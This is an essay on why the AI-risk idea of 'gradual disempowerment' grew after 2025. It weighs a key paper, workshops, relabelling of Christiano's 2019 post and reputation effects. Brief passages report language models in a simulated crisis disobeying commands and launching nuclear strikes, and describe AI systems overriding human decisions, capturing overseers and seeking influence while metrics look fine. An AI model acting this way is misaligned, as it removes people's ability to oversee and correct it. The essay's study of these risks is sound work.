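Links to Christiano's 2019 post hardly rose in 2025, but gradual failure became a much bigger topic. By mid-2026 it had a name, a paper at a major machine-learning conference, a series of workshops and its own page on the 80,000 Hours website. The topic may have grown because AI developed as the early stories described, or because the 2025 paper made the idea easier to use. The paper's authors also recruited people to work on it. Readers may merely have begun describing old posts in new terms, and some may have preferred a danger that sounds milder than AI takeover.

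### Did events support the stories?

If events explain the growing interest in these stories, that interest should have risen as people handed more work to AI. Christiano's stories required AI to improve over several years while already in wide use, and that has happened. Several other stories also required this, which weakens it as evidence for gradual failure.

Suppose someone in 2019 considers four possible futures and estimates how likely each is to include years of widespread AI use before anything decisive happens. All the numbers are invented.

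| Future | Probability in 2019 | Chance of years of wide use first | Probability after seeing those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual failure | 10% | 90% | 12.5% |
| Takeover in a slow takeoff | 10% | 90% | 12.5% |
| Takeover in a fast takeoff | 30% | 30% | 12.5% |
| No catastrophe | 50% | 90% | 62.5% |

Gradual failure has become only slightly more likely, but its share of the total risk of catastrophe has risen from a fifth to a third because fast takeover has become less likely. Someone could therefore have good reason to pay more attention to gradual failure in 2025 without being much more afraid of it.

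David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025 that the most likely future was some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a much faster takeover. He doesn't treat the slow spread of AI as evidence against takeover. He put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent.

Evidence about delegation is just as ambiguous. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported that a small share of Claude users were handing over personal decisions to it and sometimes regretting it. Delegation went wrong for these users, but they were individuals who could stop using the chatbot.

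*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives a military example. The US Defense Department is connecting its command systems and using AI to sort information and speed up commanders' decisions. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, recommended that the department develop a framework to guide its investments in the project and measure progress. If the department can't easily measure progress, it probably can't measure how much its commanders depend on the software either. However, the auditors did notice that the department needed such a framework, so this kind of oversight was still working.

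Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues, who put 12 language models in simulated crises. Some disobeyed their supervisors' commands and launched nuclear strikes. The experiment resembles the ignored order in Part II, but it was a simulation and concerns disobedience more than gradual change.

All three facts fit gradual failure, but the first two show only adoption. To find out whether people have lost control, somebody would have to switch off a system an organisation relies on and see whether the staff could still do the work. If an army can go back to its old command system in a day, it has adopted AI gradually but lost very little control.

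The timing also fits badly. Links to Christiano's post fell in 2023 and again in 2024, just as AI was coming into wide use after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Events later in 2025 could not have prompted a paper published that January, though they could have affected how readers received it.

Events may have mattered less directly. After the paper came out, Duvenaud wrote that he had spent two years asking people at the major AI laboratories, including founders, what a good future would look like after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can. He said almost none of them had thought about it much. This gap in their thinking would have become more noticeable as AGI seemed nearer, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

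### A name and a paper

In citation studies, a "prince" is a paper that draws attention to a neglected earlier one. The 2025 paper may have done this for the idea of gradual failure, though not for Christiano's post. If so, we would expect later authors to use the paper's name for the problem, even if they have no connection to the people who wrote it.

Several later works discuss gradual disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity can lose control through an accumulation of small and often rational decisions to delegate, and credits Kulveit's group with the term for this. Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, list gradual disempowerment among the military risks they think arms control could address. ICML accepted their paper a year after it published Kulveit's. Collins calls Kulveit's 2025 paper "the anchor paper"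 in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026).

The name "gradual disempowerment" probably helped, because it describes what happens in two words. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he had tried calling the same difficulty the "Phase 2" problem. That name makes sense only to readers who know that in Phase 1 people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process" needs even more explaining. However, "gradual" can suggest that there is plenty of time, and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, proposed "inexorable disempowerment" instead.

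The 2025 paper's format may also have helped. Duvenaud, discussing why researchers seldom cite Yudkowsky, said that academic papers summarise their argument, state their contribution and contrast it with other positions. Yudkowsky mostly doesn't do this, so Duvenaud found it hard to say exactly what he had claimed. Christiano's post poses a similar problem, since it took a long comment thread to establish that Part II involved military force. The 2025 paper has separate sections on the economy, culture and the state, so specialists can easily cite the part they need.

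But a paper and a catchy name weren't enough. Critch and Russell had described the production web in an academic-style paper in 2023, and Russell is one of the best-known computer scientists in the field. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk also had a clear label and appeared in a journal. Neither seems to have prompted nearly as much activity as the 2025 paper. Kulveit's group may have been luckier with timing, or their work after publication may have made the difference.

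### Workshops, groups and money

The group began organising workshops almost immediately. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) lists Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Kulveit, who all co-wrote the paper, as organisers of the first, on 14 July 2025. A second followed on 3 December in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and the organisers scheduled a third for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. The paper's other two authors, Deger Turan and David Krueger, appeared on the announced programmes of the second and third.

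If organisation explains the growth, the workshops should have produced research and attracted people who weren't already writing about the subject on LessWrong. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* gives some evidence of both. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented historical work with Allan Dafoe on how competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, then rebutted this directly, using evolutionary game theory to argue that with only two states, there is a stable outcome in which citizens keep their welfare. A speaker from Peking University described experiments on how language models' output changes what people write, which then feeds back into the models and can lock in a belief.

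In 2020 Sam Clarke suggested studying Part I with game theory and historical cases, and hardly anyone did. Five years later people were presenting both kinds of work at one workshop and disagreeing about the results. They may not have got the idea from Clarke, but their work is much better evidence that people were using Part I than another link to an old post would be.

The later programmes were broader. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* includes the economist Anton Korinek, Kasirzadeh, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind on "Resisting Disempowerment". *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement of the Berkeley meeting, lists both Christiano and Critch as speakers. Others were crediting Christiano with an early prediction of disaster, but his talk, "A typical, reasonably-good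 future", was on a different subject.

The field is still small. The organiser who summarised the first workshop thought it would help to show outsiders "just how undeveloped thinking in this area is", and complained that the best plan available was still to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. Asked about funding priorities, Duvenaud said that work on AI systems that turn on people was still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline", meaning that fewer projects were ready to start.

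The evidence about funding is the weakest part of this explanation. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that the institute, part of the University of Toronto, supported the July 2025 meeting. But Duvenaud holds a chair there, so this support doesn't show that outside funders had made the subject a priority.

Collins lists four organisations working on gradual disempowerment "or at least noting" it. Two of them, the AI Objectives Institute and the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, include people who wrote the paper. For the other two, Collins quotes only general warnings that people could become enfeebled. Kulveit's group, Alignment of Complex Systems, announced itself in June 2022, well before the paper, and may have made the paper possible.

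There are a few signs of independent growth. In April 2026 the machine-learning conference ICLR hosted P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* in Rio de Janeiro. The workshop mainly asked which research would stay relevant after AGI, but it accepted a paper that extends the 2025 thesis, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026). Sahoo argues that governments concentrate on visible crises and overlook hidden structural risks. In this account, institutions then delegate more to AI because people are slower, people lose the skills they no longer practise, and resistance becomes harder.

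### New descriptions of an old post

Once a thesis has a name, readers start looking for people who said it earlier. An old text can then seem to become more important when only its description has changed. If this explanation is right, descriptions of the 2019 post written after 2025 should concentrate on the parts that resemble the newer work.

Before 2025, readers mostly valued the post as an account of familiar AI risks in a slow takeoff. One reader of the *2019 Review* saw Part II as an old-fashioned treacherous turn spread across many systems, and DeepMind's team classified it as power-seeking. Later texts describe the post quite differently. They include Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) and *The Veto Variable* (2026), which studies why AI systems might override human decisions even with a sensible goal.

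| Text | Its description of the 2019 post | Part it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025 | An argument that sudden disempowerment is unlikely | Both |
| *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, August 2025 | Similar to a scenario with some misalignment but no power-seeking | Part I |
| Collins, May 2026 | "A precursor to the gradual disempowerment thesis" | Part I |
| *The Veto Variable*, September 2026 | "the nearest informal ancestor" of its account of training | Part II |

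A commenter pointed out that the first description was wrong about Part II, and Duvenaud agreed and promised to fix it. Collins summarises the post as humanity going out with a whimper once human reasoning can't compete with AI, which is a fair summary of Part I but omits Part II. Davidson is more careful, noting that the scenario he has in mind probably involves better alignment than Christiano assumed. He also doubts that gradual disempowerment is an important risk in its own right, because he thinks its most convincing versions depend either on misalignment or on a few people gaining most of the power.

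Unlike most of the papers, *The Veto Variable* names Christiano's Part II as its precursor. It credits him with seeing that influence-seeking patterns can spread through training while every measured objective looks fine, but says he had no way to calculate why a system with a correct welfare goal would lose so little by capturing its overseers. It also names an earlier precursor, Alexis de Tocqueville, who in the nineteenth century described a mild, protective government that keeps its people in "perpetual childhood".

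The reading list also includes older work, such as Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on automation, which pointed out that operators who handle only the exceptional cases get too little practice to handle them well. Tocqueville and Bainbridge were both recognised before 2026, so a later citation doesn't show that recognition was delayed. Calling an older text a precursor shows that the later writer sees a resemblance, but the older text may not have influenced anyone.

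Relabelling explains the 2019 post's new standing fairly well, since descriptions of the post changed far more than links to it did. But it can't explain why gradual failure became a bigger topic, because people have to care about a thesis before they look for earlier versions of it.

### Did Christiano's reputation matter?

People looking for an early gradual-failure story may have chosen Christiano's post because it was already famous. It may have become famous partly because of his standing among AI safety researchers, or because voters followed one another. If so, the early endorsement is weaker evidence of how well readers understood the argument.

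Reputation can't have been the only factor, because *Another (outer) alignment failure story* was by the same author and came only 18th in its year. The moderators reported in the *2019 Review* that Review votes had correlated little with posts' karma in each of the first two years. For the posts of 2018, a LessWrong user put the correlation at 0.355, or 0.425 with one outlier removed. Squaring these figures shows that karma could account for about 13 to 18 per cent of the variation in votes.

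The relationship was fairly clear up to about 150 karma and less clear above that. One commenter took this as weak evidence that very popular posts had attracted extra upvotes because they were popular. Others offered more innocent explanations, for instance that people vote on what they have read, and high-karma posts are easier to find.

In the extreme case, the post finished on −140. One of the moderators doubted that it would have done so badly if voters hadn't known who wrote it, and worried that the vote had partly ranked posts by prestige. So an author's reputation could affect Review votes, at least when people disliked the author.

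This evidence doesn't settle whether readers upvoted Christiano's post on its merits or out of deference, since either would produce high karma and a high vote. Deference to Christiano in particular would hardly show in a correlation across more than a hundred posts by many authors. The detailed figures also describe the posts of 2018, a year before his. Giving readers the text without his name would have been a better test, but too many of them would now recognise it.

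### Is it a more comfortable worry than takeover?

Richard Ngo, who had questioned Part II in 2019, suspects that gradual disempowerment appeals to people partly because it sounds milder. He thinks many of Christiano's writings were valuable corrections to Yudkowsky's view of AI risk. But he also thinks they gave "intellectual cover" to people, especially at AI companies, who wanted to do safety work that wasn't meant to scale to much more powerful systems. He predicted that people would misuse the newer term in the same way. Someone uncomfortable with the idea of AI takeover could talk about gradual disempowerment instead and still belong to the AI safety community.

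Ngo's example is the Vox article about *What failure looks like*. He thinks Christiano and Vox both wanted to distance themselves from Yudkowsky's scenarios, so Christiano played down the robot armies and Vox misread him in a way that played them down even more. Christiano gave a different reason at the time, saying he expected AI systems to win by easier means than war. The effect on readers was the same whichever explanation is right.

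Ngo said he would avoid the term "gradual disempowerment" and put his own work under headings such as "understanding power". Kulveit accepted that there was some risk of the term being misused, but said this mostly didn't match his experience so far. He also thought "understanding power" couldn't replace it, because that phrase names a field of study and people need a word for the thing that might happen. He and his co-authors had deliberately avoided turning their term into a brand, and called their workshops "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria" even though the paper's name would often have been easier to use.

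Kulveit didn't think gradual disempowerment was an especially convenient idea for people at AI companies either. He described a "funny coalition" that would rather not think about it. Some members expect AI to kill everyone very soon and see gradual disempowerment as a distraction. Others are optimistic about alignment and want a good company to win the race. A third group would prefer AI safety to be a neat technical puzzle with no politics in it.

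Ngo answered that he wouldn't expect much misuse yet, because the people involved so far were sincere and mostly accepted the risk of takeover already. His concern was that gradual disempowerment is "much more convenient than 'AI takeover'", even if it isn't convenient in itself. He softened his position on the term, saying he would use it for the specific danger but not as a label for a group of people or ideas. Another participant worried about a different misuse, in which people who mainly care about the present harms of AI take over the term and it becomes a party-political issue.

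Kulveit's experience is limited evidence, because people who want an excuse to ignore AI takeover are unlikely to seek out a workshop he runs. But Ngo's reply largely rules out social convenience as an explanation of the growth so far. If the people who took up the idea already believed in takeover risk, they didn't do so to avoid that belief. Ngo gave a keynote at the July 2025 workshop, and Duvenaud had led a team at Anthropic that tested models for signs of misalignment. Ngo may still be right about what happens next, and a sign of that would be people starting to talk about gradual disempowerment and no longer talking about takeover.

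### Which explanation has the most support?

The 2025 paper is the strongest explanation for the idea's growth, because almost everyone who has taken up the idea since then uses the paper's name or cites it. The organising that followed is a close second. Relabelling ranks third, although it best explains why the 2019 post looks more prophetic now. Events probably made readers more receptive, but they rank fourth because interest didn't follow the spread of AI at all closely. Social convenience ranks last, since even the main proponent of that explanation expects it to matter mostly in the future.

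The top two explanations, the 2025 paper and the organising around it, are hard to separate because the same six people were behind both. One way to separate them would be to take every new paper on gradual disempowerment and find out how its authors came to the subject. If most had only read the 2025 paper, without attending a workshop, working with its authors or taking a course that taught it, the paper would have been enough by itself. If most had come through those other routes, the organising would deserve more of the credit. The few known cases are mixed. Fujimoto and Benz work at a national laboratory and have no obvious connection with the group, but Sahoo wrote as a fellow of a mentorship programme for alignment researchers, and Collins found the subject through the weekly discussions on an AI strategy course.
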